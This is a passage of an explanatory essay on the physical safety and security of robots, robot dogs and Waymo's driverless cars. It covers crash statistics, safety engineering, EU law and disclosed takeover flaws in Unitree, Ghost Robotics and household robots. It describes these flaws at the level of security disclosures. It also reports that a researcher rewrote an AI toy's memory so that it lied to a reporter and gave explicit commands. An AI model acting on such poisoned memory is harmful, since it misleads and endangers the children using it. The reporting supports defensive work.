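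There are more studies of humanoid robot safety than confirmed injuries from these robots, probably because few of them work among the public yet. Their most obvious physical danger is falling, because they stand on two legs. If a 60 kg humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 J, even if the robot was standing still. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, including falls, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity.

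Four-legged robots are cheaper, and some are already privately owned. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) recounts how one owner planned to have a Unitree robot dog guard his chickens but gave up the idea because its lidar covered too little of the area behind and around it, and he feared it would trample them. Accident statistics do not include hazards like this, which someone notices before they cause harm.

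### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo's cars have by far the best statistics of any machine covered here, because the company publishes their mileage. Waymo compares their crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The totals below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes, except for the pedestrian row, which it gives directly.

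| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |

Many of Waymo's collisions are also minor. Of those it reported to the federal government, excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 per cent changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

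Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that driverless-car companies must send to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven, leaving out motorways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used these methods in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles.

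Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes because people don't report an estimated 32 per cent of them to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo but seems fair, although the estimate is national and might be wrong for particular cities. Without the adjustment, the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers would fall from about 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo would still have had about 74 per cent fewer. The figures for serious injuries and airbags don't include this adjustment.

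Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, which makes its safety record look worse. In October 2026, for example, a speeding car in Atlanta hit another vehicle, then crossed the road and struck a Waymo that had stopped to let it pass. Two people in the speeding car reported serious injuries, according to the company's account, which is reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Such a count measures how often the cars are involved in harm, but it is a poor measure of how often their software makes a dangerous mistake.

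The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They put 22 per cent of 736 crashes in that category, and 64 of them involved driverless Waymo cars. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

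The two analyses agree closely on injuries overall but differ widely on San Francisco. IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes there, whereas Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. Both could be true if the cars avoid serious collisions in dense traffic but still have a fair number of minor ones. By Waymo's figures, human drivers also have over three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so the same injury crash rate for its cars would be a larger percentage reduction there.

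### What the comparison cannot settle

Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it would take a billion. A rough calculation supports him. In 2025, 36,640 people died on US roads, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which is about one death per 87 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would be expected to produce about three deaths. Even if the cars were no safer than people, there would be about a 4 per cent chance of no deaths and a much larger chance of one or two. Over a billion miles, the expected number would be between 11 and 12, enough to make a large improvement hard to mistake for luck.

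Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths, which it doesn't report separately. It points instead to simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The results are encouraging but weaker evidence, because they depend on the company's own reconstruction of what everyone else would have done.

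Koopman's second objection is that most of the driving was in cities with good weather. Waymo concedes that neither its own figures nor the human ones include much snow. Waymo also cannot adjust its data for the time of day. Gizmodo describes a study that matched crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles. It found that automated vehicles had fewer accidents overall, but 5.25 times the accident rate at dawn and dusk and nearly twice the rate in turns. But results for automated vehicles in general may not hold for Waymo. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* objects to judging the company by competitors such as Cruise. It also argues that critics who point to strange mistakes, like driving into floodwater, should compare them with how often people do dangerous things that the cars would not.

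Some critics want a tougher comparison than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or in an old car. Waymo partly answers them by citing a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 per cent fewer than recent models. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference. Waymo knows of no public data good enough to compare its cars with professional drivers. Impact NYC, a New York group, concluded that Waymo's cars have serious crashes more often than New York's hired cars. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the finding. By Waymo's count, ordinary drivers have almost four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so differences in crash rates between fleets in different cities may largely reflect differences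 in their streets.

Many of the cars are also empty, with nobody inside to be hurt, which probably explains only a small part of the result. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes did.

All of this concerns one company. Others do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that inconsistent data leave no common standard for judging safety claims. IIHS considers the federal system too weak to monitor a large expansion.

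Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into how 2,895 Waymo vehicles behaved around school buses, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Waymo had changed its software a year earlier to stop the cars from driving past stopped buses, but most of the reported incidents came after that change, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, but repeating this error might one day kill a child.

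### The harm that machines prevent

If Waymo's estimate is right, its cars have been involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. In that case, delaying automated cars would also lead to injuries. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study which found that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. An article in The New Republic cautions against expecting too much soon, because the United States had fewer than 4,000 robotaxis at the time, compared with 285 million registered vehicles.

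The same reasoning applies to dangerous work. Factories first used robots for jobs that were repetitive, dull or dangerous, and a fair account would weigh the deaths they caused against the injuries people would have suffered doing those jobs by hand. The figures from Germany and the United States include only the harm robots caused. The benefit of a robot that inspects high-voltage equipment or carries supplies along a mined road could be large even if it often fails, because a broken robot is a much smaller loss than a dead technician or soldier.

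Premise 2 is about how bad a failure can be, so none of this refutes it. A car that crashes a fifth as often still has 224,000 J of kinetic energy at 48 km/h. But the benefits count against concluding from the premise that society would be safer with fewer such machines.

### Attacks that caused physical damage

The incidents described so far were accidents, as far as anyone has publicly established. Computer attacks with physical consequences have also happened, though the best-known ones hit fixed equipment:

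- In 2000 a man whom a council in Queensland, Australia, had refused a job interfered with its sewage pumps by radio. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks and waterways in Maroochy Shire.
- In 2008 a 14-year-old in Łódź, Poland, used a home-made remote control to move the points on the city's tram tracks. Four trams derailed and twelve people suffered injuries.
- Stuxnet, a malicious program that came to light in 2010, changed the speed of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while their operators saw normal readings. It may have destroyed about a thousand of them.
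- In 2014 Germany's information-security agency reported that intruders had got into a steelworks' network and caused failures that left staff unable to shut down a blast furnace properly. The plant suffered heavy damage.

There are probably others, since companies and governments often have reasons to keep quiet. Of these four, only the tram attack is known to have injured people. The boy controlled a small actuator in the track, not the trams themselves, and the moving trams supplied the energy, much as the bus did in Tallinn.

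Outside war, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an intruder taking over a drone, mule, maintenance robot or self-driving vehicle and injuring someone with it. Researchers have taken over such machines in laboratories, so the lack of cases does not mean that it is impossible. It is also rather weak evidence that it has never happened, because investigators need good records from inside the machine to tell an intrusion from a malfunction, and these may not exist or the manufacturer may keep them. Two years after a security robot knocked down a toddler in California, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues still described the cause as unknown. Nothing suggests an attack in that case, but it cannot be ruled out while the cause is unknown.

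## Accident and attack: why safety and security are different tasks

Designers have to prepare for both malfunctions and intrusions, and they use similar methods for each, starting with a list of things that could go wrong. Safety engineers list events that happen by chance, while security engineers list what an attacker might do on purpose, possibly after reading the safety engineers' list.

### Estimating accidents

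Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry linen and medicines. The robot's engineers could follow IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. As Cardenas summarises the method, engineers identify the hazards, estimate how likely each failure is and how bad its consequences would be, and design the system to meet the resulting requirements.

One hazard is that the mule keeps moving while a patient stands in its path. The standard grades consequences as negligible (minor injuries at worst), marginal (major injuries), critical (one death) or catastrophic (several deaths). A loaded mule could kill a frail patient by pinning them against a wall, so the engineers would grade this hazard as critical. They would then estimate how often people step in front of the mule and how often its obstacle detection fails.

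Finally, they set a failure rate they will tolerate. For a function that works continuously, level 2 of IEC 61508 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level 3 fewer than one per ten million. If a thousand mules each work 5,000 hours a year, a fleet that only just meets level 3 will have a dangerous failure about every two years. Many of these failures will hurt nobody because the corridor is empty. The hospital can compare the remaining risk with the injuries porters cause when pushing heavy trolleys.

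This method works because physical faults occur at fairly stable rates. Publishing a bearing's weaknesses doesn't make it wear out sooner, so records from older machines are a reasonable guide to new ones of the same design.

### Anticipating attackers

The security engineer starts with people who might want to interfere with the mule, such as a thief who wants the medicines, a dismissed technician, or a gang that hopes to extort money from the hospital. The engineer then lists their ways in, such as the Wi-Fi, the service socket, the supplier that sends updates and the sensors, and works out what each person could do through each one.

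*Security Modelling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2024) distinguishes *threat modelling*, which engineers do early to anticipate attacks, from *attack modelling*, which studies the methods of particular attackers once a system is in operation. The review, which narrowed 428 articles to 15, concludes that threat models from the design stage are unlikely to anticipate methods that attackers develop later. This is a serious weakness for a machine that may work for many years.

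The likelihood of an attack is harder to estimate than a failure rate. The chance that someone robs the mule depends on what it carries, who knows about it and whether there are easier targets nearby. If the hospital starts using it to carry opioids, the chance goes up even though the machine hasn't changed. Security engineers therefore often settle for rough grades of likelihood, or ask how much time and skill an attack would take.

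Attackers can also make rare events happen together. Huang and colleagues describe a six-month intrusion, adapted from one author's professional experience, into a control network with no outside connection. The attackers got into the organisation's office network and then an engineer's computer, and the engineer's USB stick carried their software into the control network. The software suppressed alarms before it interfered with the equipment. A safety analysis might treat a silent alarm and a misbehaving valve as two unlikely faults and multiply their probabilities, which would be wrong here because the attackers caused both.

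### Two sensors and one signal

That multiplication is where the safety method fails against an attacker. Suppose the mule has two identical obstacle sensors and can work safely with either. Each fails once in 10,000 hours, so the probability p that a given sensor fails in a given hour is 1 in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

p × p = 1 in 100,000,000

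One mule running day and night would take about 11,400 years to reach 100 million hours. Even the fleet of a thousand would have such a double failure only once in 20 years.

The calculation holds only if the mule detects a failed sensor within the hour and stops for repair. If a technician finds failed sensors only at a check every 1,000 hours, each sensor has about a 1 in 10 chance of failing between checks. Both then fail in about one interval in a hundred, or once in 100,000 hours, which makes the pair a thousand times less reliable than it is with detection within the hour.

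Independence is a more fragile assumption. The two sensors may share a power supply, a program or a batch of faulty chips. A *common-cause failure* is one fault or attack that disables several parts, or several machines, at once. Safety engineers often allow for it by assuming that some fraction β of failures affects both sensors. The probability of a double failure per hour is then roughly

p² + βp

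If β is only 1 per cent, the second term is 1 in a million, a hundred times larger than the first. If failures were independent, the pair would comfortably meet level 3, but with the second term included it just misses level 2.

When the signal is deliberate, β is no longer small. A signal that deceives one sensor will probably deceive an identical one beside it, and the attacker can choose a moment when someone is in the way. The chance that both sensors fail during an attack is then close to 1. Sensor testing can't reveal how often attacks happen, because that depends on people. A third identical sensor would cut the accidental rate to once in a trillion hours if its failures were also independent, but it might add no protection against the signal. A sensor of a different kind helps more, because the attacker has to deceive it by other means at the same time.

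Cardenas argues that protections against accidents usually assume independent failures without malice, and that attackers can most easily get past a protection where its assumptions are wrong. Software for electricity grids, for example, looks for faulty readings by checking whether the readings are consistent with one another. This works well against accidents because random faults seldom produce readings that agree. But researchers showed that the software accepts false readings if an attacker makes them consistent with a plausible state of the grid.

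Grid engineers also follow a rule that the system must survive the loss of any one component. The rule relies on protective equipment reacting as its operators configured it, and an attacker might change the configuration first. Attackers used the malicious program Triton to target the safety system of an industrial plant, which is supposed to act when everything else has failed.

### Patches, stop buttons and locked doors

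Measures that improve security sometimes make a machine less safe. One example is the conflict Schneier describes between quick fixes and prior approval. A change to the mule's Wi-Fi program might slow the program that looks for obstacles, so assessors may have to approve the software again. Cardenas mentions a power plant that shut down because a computer restarted after a patch. Huang and colleagues note that owners seldom update such systems because changes can affect reliability or safety, so known weaknesses accumulate.

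Engineers can reduce this conflict by putting the safety functions on a separate controller. If the mule's bumper cuts power to the wheels without using the Wi-Fi program, the maker can patch that program without having the bumper reassessed, as long as it shows that nothing in the patched part can disable the bumper. If the flaw is in the safety controller itself, the owner can take the mule off the network while assessors check the fix. Keeping security fixes separate from new features also helps, because a small change is easier to assess. So does letting the owner choose when to install them, since an update could otherwise restart the mule halfway through a lift door.

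An emergency stop button should not require a password, because anyone near a machine should be able to stop it, including a visitor who has never seen such a machine before. But an open stop control also lets a prankster halt the machine. The usual answer is to let anybody press the button but allow only an authorised person to restart the machine. Only someone within reach can press a physical button, but a stop command sent by radio can come from farther away, so it should require authentication.

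This arrangement works only if stopping is harmless. Cutting a drone's motors over a crowd could kill someone, so its designers would have to restrict the command or replace it with a controlled landing.

Medical devices raise a similar problem. Cardenas points out that paramedics may need access to a device that refuses unauthorised connections. One compromise is to allow emergency access only from within touching distance and to record each use. This keeps out distant attackers but leaves some risk from anyone standing next to the patient.

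Locks that keep intruders out can also trap people inside. A fence and a locked gate keep thieves away from an industrial robot and workers out of its path, but a worker trapped inside must be able to leave at once. The gate can therefore require a card to enter but only a push on a handle to leave, and opening it can cut the robot's power. If an electric lock opens whenever the power fails, a thief can get in by cutting the power, but if it stays locked, it may trap someone. A mechanical handle on the inside mostly solves this because escape no longer depends on electricity. Driverless taxis have much the same problem, since passengers have to get out after a crash but strangers should not be able to get in during a ride.

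### A severity score that leaves out injury

Organisations with hundreds of software flaws need to decide which to fix first. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer-security response teams, maintains it. Each score comes with a *vector*, a line of abbreviations that shows how the analyst reached the number.

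In July 2026 INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published three flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics. One of them, CVE-2026-12989, lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi control its movements and emergency stop without a password. According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), it scores 8.7, which counts as high, and there was no reported fix. The vector has these fields, with meanings from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023):

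| Field | Value | Meaning for this flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Adjacent | The attacker must be on the same local network |
| Attack complexity | Low | There is no security mechanism to get round |
| Attack requirements | None | The attack needs no special conditions |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account |
| User interaction | None | Nobody else has to do anything |
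| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system | High for all three | The attacker can do serious damage to all three in the robot |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of subsequent systems | None for all three | There is no effect on anything beyond the robot |

INCIBE's analysts followed the rules, though the last row looks wrong for a robot that can walk into people. FIRST's document mentions human safety among the things a flaw can affect downstream, but analysts can count harm to people only in a separate group of fields, which each user fills in for their own site. A document server with the same vector would therefore also score 8.7.

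The mismatch is plainer in an earlier advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025). It describes a flaw that could give an attacker full control of the robot and so lead to physical damage to it or its surroundings, but the flaw's vector also has "none" for every effect beyond the robot. The flaw scored 7.0.

Version 4 of the system, which came out in November 2023, does have an optional Safety field. According to CERT/CC's *Safety*, whoever publishes a flaw can set the field to "present" if the consequences would include major injuries or worse, or "negligible" if they would be milder. The field never changes the score. Neither of INCIBE's advisories includes a value for it, but FIRST warns that a missing value does not mean there is no danger.

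The fields that users fill in themselves change the score. If a hospital marks the July flaw as a danger to people, the score rises from 8.7 to about 9.8, and the rating from high to critical.

It makes sense to leave that judgement to the user, because a Vision 60 inspecting an empty tunnel endangers hardly anyone, while the same robot in a busy corridor might injure several people. But a user who sorts flaws by their published scores will rank the robot's flaw level with the document server's. Publishers could help by always filling in the Safety field for machines with actuators. This would give users a reason to calculate their own scores, although it wouldn't change the published one.

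### Laws that combine the two tasks

For a long time, a machine could meet its safety rules without anyone considering an attacker. Lindhout and Reniers (2025) reviewed 190 sources in *Recent Cyber-Physical-System developments and their safety & security management risk factors* and found that standards tend to follow new technology instead of guiding it. They counted 42 standards relevant to cyber-physical systems, but designers still had none for some basic questions, such as how to arrange sensors so that a robot reliably detects people. Some of this is out of date, because they searched the literature in 2022 and list the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard.

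The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers cybersecurity where it affects the robot's safety. It is voluntary, but following it can help a manufacturer show that a robot complies with the law.

The EU Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, by the Swedish research institute RISE. The regulation covers most mules and maintenance robots, while aircraft and road vehicles have their own rules. Its section on protection against corruption deals with both accidental and deliberate changes to the software and data on which safety depends. *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, in the Spanish trade publication Interempresas, explains that machines will have to identify the software they need to run safely and keep evidence of every intervention in it, including authorised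 ones. This evidence could help an investigator tell an intrusion from a malfunction.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) sets out its timetable. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw once there is reliable evidence that someone has maliciously exploited it. They must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report on a 14-day deadline. They generally don't have to report a flaw that only researchers have found. INCIBE lists no exploitation of the Vision 60 flaws, so on that information the manufacturer would not have to report them.

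Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to put new products on the market without known exploitable weaknesses, subject to a risk assessment, and fix weaknesses without delay throughout a stated support period. Selling a new robot in Europe with a published, unfixed flaw would then be much harder. The first European standard to support the Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

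UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity in road vehicles. Before a carmaker gets approval for a vehicle type, it has to show that it identifies cyber threats, tests its protections and watches for attacks on vehicles already sold. The EU has applied the regulation to new types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not apply it, so it does not govern Waymo's service there.

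Under the EU's original AI Act, a camera system that uses AI to brake a forklift would have had to meet the Act's own requirements for high-risk AI, including those on training data, cybersecurity and quality management. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers argued that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap, so they moved machinery to a part of the AI Act that leaves the detailed rules to the sector's own law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The change took effect on 27 July, and the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

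Trade unions object that the replacement requirements do not exist yet. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the software were at fault. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write the missing requirements into the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard cannot create a protection the law does not guarantee.

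There are also very few such standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

The immediate loss for workers is smaller than the unions' essay suggests, though. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in other regulated products do not apply until 2 August 2028 either, so the amendment did not remove a protection already in force. Whether workers lose protection later depends largely on whether the Commission meets its deadline and keeps the requirements as strict as the originals.

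### How long a certificate stays true

Mayoral-Vilches, of Alias Robotics, argues that AI has undermined the idea of certifying a product's security at the point of sale. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the assessment considers the weaknesses known at that time. A week later, an AI agent might find another for around $100 per attempt, and attackers could then exploit an unchanged machine that had passed every check. The certificate would remain valid, because the law requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification to the product. By contrast, a bearing's failure rate does not depend on what anyone has discovered about it.

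Across 3,549 flaws with known exploits, the median time between publication and exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 in 2021, about 5 in 2023 and zero in 2025. The sample includes only flaws for which an exploit exists, so the data do not mean that attackers exploit half of all flaws on the first day. AI cannot be the whole cause because, as Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges, much of the fall came before capable agents existed. Still, a two-month safety review would have fitted within the 2021 median, but it would take longer than the 2023 and 2025 medians.

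He proposes making certification continuous, with AI agents that keep testing and repairing a product under human supervision. In his company's trials, an attacking agent achieved 79 per cent of its goals against an unprotected humanoid robot and 14 per cent against one with the company's defensive software. For a robotic lawn mower, the figures were 75 and 8 per cent. The company tested its own software under controlled conditions, so the results are better evidence that such a defence can work than of how well it would work elsewhere.

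A supporter of the Act can reply that it already relies on more than the certificate. Manufacturers have to update their risk assessments, test regularly and supply fixes during the support period, and being able to find weaknesses cheaply helps them do this. They can run the same agents before a sale and every week afterwards, and they have the advantage of the source code. Mayoral-Vilches himself cites an experiment with 23 contests in which defending agents patched 54 per cent of the weaknesses, while attacking agents got in through 28 per cent. The defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant when they also had to prevent every intrusion and keep the systems running.

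This reply is strong for ordinary software but weaker for robots. A manufacturer might find a flaw overnight and still need weeks to show that the fix does not affect the brakes. A defensive agent that can block commands also needs its own safety analysis, because it could mistake a genuine stop command for an attack. Manufacturers can ease both problems by denying the agent access to the brakes and their controller. The agent can then change the network software every week without reopening the safety approval.

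## Who can make the machine move: intruders, suppliers and owners

A robot carries out any command its software accepts, whoever sent it. The owner can send commands, and so, usually, can a supplier who can update the software. An intruder can too if the machine or the company's servers fail to check where commands come from. Any of these people may be able to move many machines at once.

A proper check establishes both who is sending a command (*authentication*) and what that sender may do (*authorisation*). A hotel door lock, for example, has to recognise a genuine key card but reject one for the room next door.

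### Commands from a stranger nearby

The Vision 60's open control page, which let anyone on the robot's Wi-Fi steer it or trigger its emergency stop, followed a similar flaw. In October 2025 INCIBE reported that the robot and its control tablet exchanged messages without encryption or authentication. An outsider who listened in could impersonate the tablet and take full control. The robot also has a mobile-phone connection, so the outsider might not have to be near it. Its sockets were also unprotected, so someone alone with the robot for a minute could gain lasting access to its network.

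The messages follow a format derived from MAVLink, a public protocol that many drones use. INCIBE believes this makes an attack more likely. An open format is not a mistake in itself, though, since MAVLink has an option for signing messages, which protects the robot even from someone who knows the format.

Two of the flaws from July 2026 affect the operator. According to INCIBE, one could let someone with a modified app join a session unnoticed, watch the video and interfere with some functions. The other would let a person on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. The operator is often the person best placed to notice that the robot is about to hit somebody, so locking them out also removes a safeguard against accidents.

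INCIBE lists no fix and no known exploitation for any of the six flaws. The lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring, because the Vision 60's users include armed forces, which rarely disclose that an intruder has taken control of their equipment.

The G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, weighs about 41 kg and costs about $20,000. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take over the G1 EDU, the version for research and education. One worked from the robot's own network, and the other began over Bluetooth from anywhere within range.

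To keep out Bluetooth intruders, Unitree's robot gave nearby devices only an encrypted package, which Unitree's servers alone could open. But *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the servers opened it for any logged-in Unitree customer without checking that the customer owned the robot. Other mistakes in the software then gave the intruder control of the computer that runs the robot's walking.

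Laflamme warns that an intruder could switch off the robot's collision detection. A G1 moving at 2 metres per second has about 82 J of kinetic energy, less than the 0.9 kg drone has in level flight, but the robot could still knock over a child or fall on someone.

Unitree repaired the servers in July, before Laflamme published. That stopped the attack as he had demonstrated it, but an intruder who already had a robot's key could still carry it out, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Fixing the flaws inside the robot required new software on each machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists versions up to 1.5.2 as vulnerable. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and it reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked this himself, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*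 (2026).

*Critical Active Exploitation Alert*, published by the security company Rescana, is poor evidence that anyone has attacked a G1 outside a test. Despite the title, its summary describes only what an attacker could do.

A hijacked G1 could also attack other G1s within Bluetooth range. Laflamme tried this with two robots in one room. A year earlier, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre had found a similar flaw in four Unitree models, two four-legged and two humanoid, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). They warned that infected robots could find and take over others without human help.

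How far such an infection would travel depends on how closely the robots stand together. Let R be the average number of new robots that each infected robot reaches before someone cleans it. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an average total of

1 / (1 − R)

robots, counting the first. With R = 0.5, that is only two. Laboratories and universities that own one or two G1s each, far apart, would probably have a low R. In a warehouse with 50 of them in range of one another, the infection could reach them all. Premise 6 therefore needs a small extension, since an intruder could move many machines without any central control system.

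### One key for thousands of machines

The largest exposures so far have involved household robots. A researcher known as tokay0 found that Shark robot vacuums identified themselves to Amazon's cloud service with digital certificates, but the service did not restrict each certificate to its own vacuum. Someone who extracted the certificate from one Shark could send commands to others in the same cloud region. The security tester Edwin Shuttleworth calls this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" (Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*).

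Tokay0 bought two vacuums and used one to control the other. On models with the right hardware, he could also see the live camera picture, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. In 24 hours of watching one region, he saw over 1.5 million serial numbers, and about 674,000 of them gave a reply associated with the command feature. He took over only his own vacuums, so the second figure is an estimate of how many an attacker might have reached.

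He reported the flaw to the manufacturer, SharkNinja, on 1 March 2026, and it was still open when he published his findings, according to Tom's Hardware. SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July by changing permissions in the cloud, so owners did not have to do anything. The company told the review site Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the problem (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026). There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

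Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, found a similar flaw when he tried to steer his own vacuum, a DJI Romo, with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the token that proved he owned it. Fortune (2026) reports that the servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could access their cameras and microphones and draw floor plans of strangers' homes. Finding the flaw took much less expertise than it would have a few years earlier, which probably matters more than any single case.

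In October 2026 Azdoufal also had access to what appeared to be all 68,000 active Eiliko robots, talking toys from Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes 13 million stored conversations and more than 31,000 children's profiles. With a reporter's permission, he rewrote one toy's memory. The toy then called the reporter by the wrong name and claimed that her parents had died in a car crash, and in a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. When asked, it still advised against getting into a stranger's car. Azdoufal said that an attacker could change the whole fleet at once, though he changed only one toy in his demonstration. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure.

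These tests changed the toy's speech but did not affect its motors. A toy can still alter its surroundings by frightening or persuading a child into acting, much as the software agent with the basement valve acted through a hired person, and a seven-year-old is less likely than a plumber to refuse.

Attackers may also get in through software updates. *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that several Ecovacs vacuums downloaded code without checking its integrity, so an attacker might send them malicious updates. One of the few documented cases of real abuse also involved Ecovacs vacuums. In May 2024 intruders took over vacuums in several American homes, shouted racist insults through their speakers and, in Los Angeles, chased a dog with one. Nobody reported an injury.

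Unitree's G1 robot posed a more serious risk to people standing nearby. In 2025, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao told a conference of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, that a flaw in Unitree's cloud management let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. An attacker did not need to be within Bluetooth range.

The evidence for premise 6 is therefore uneven. Researchers have repeatedly found a single key that gives access to thousands of machines, but most of those machines are too weak to hurt a healthy adult, and their cameras are a bigger worry than their movement. With heavier robots, researchers have usually shown control of one or two at a time. Driverless taxis are heavy, fast and numerous, but there is no public case of an intruder controlling a fleet of them.

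### What a database of flaws can tell

Robot flaws are an old problem. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes 2017 tests in which the company's researchers found nearly 50 flaws in just over a dozen robots. There was no count across the industry.

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the main counts from its first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

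| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All records: an attacker can work over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot records: an attacker can work over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records: there is confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot records: the flaw could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

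The 79 per cent figure covers AI software as well as robots, and most AI software is on a network, so the 167 robot records are better evidence about robots. Only 8 of the 1,134 records describe flaws that require someone to touch the hardware, but that may partly be because researchers look more for flaws that work from a distance, which get more attention.

Half the robot flaws have no confirmed fix, compared with a tenth of those in AI software. Some manufacturers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, so the share still unfixed is probably lower than half, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Fixes for robots also take longer to check, and the owner often has to install them.

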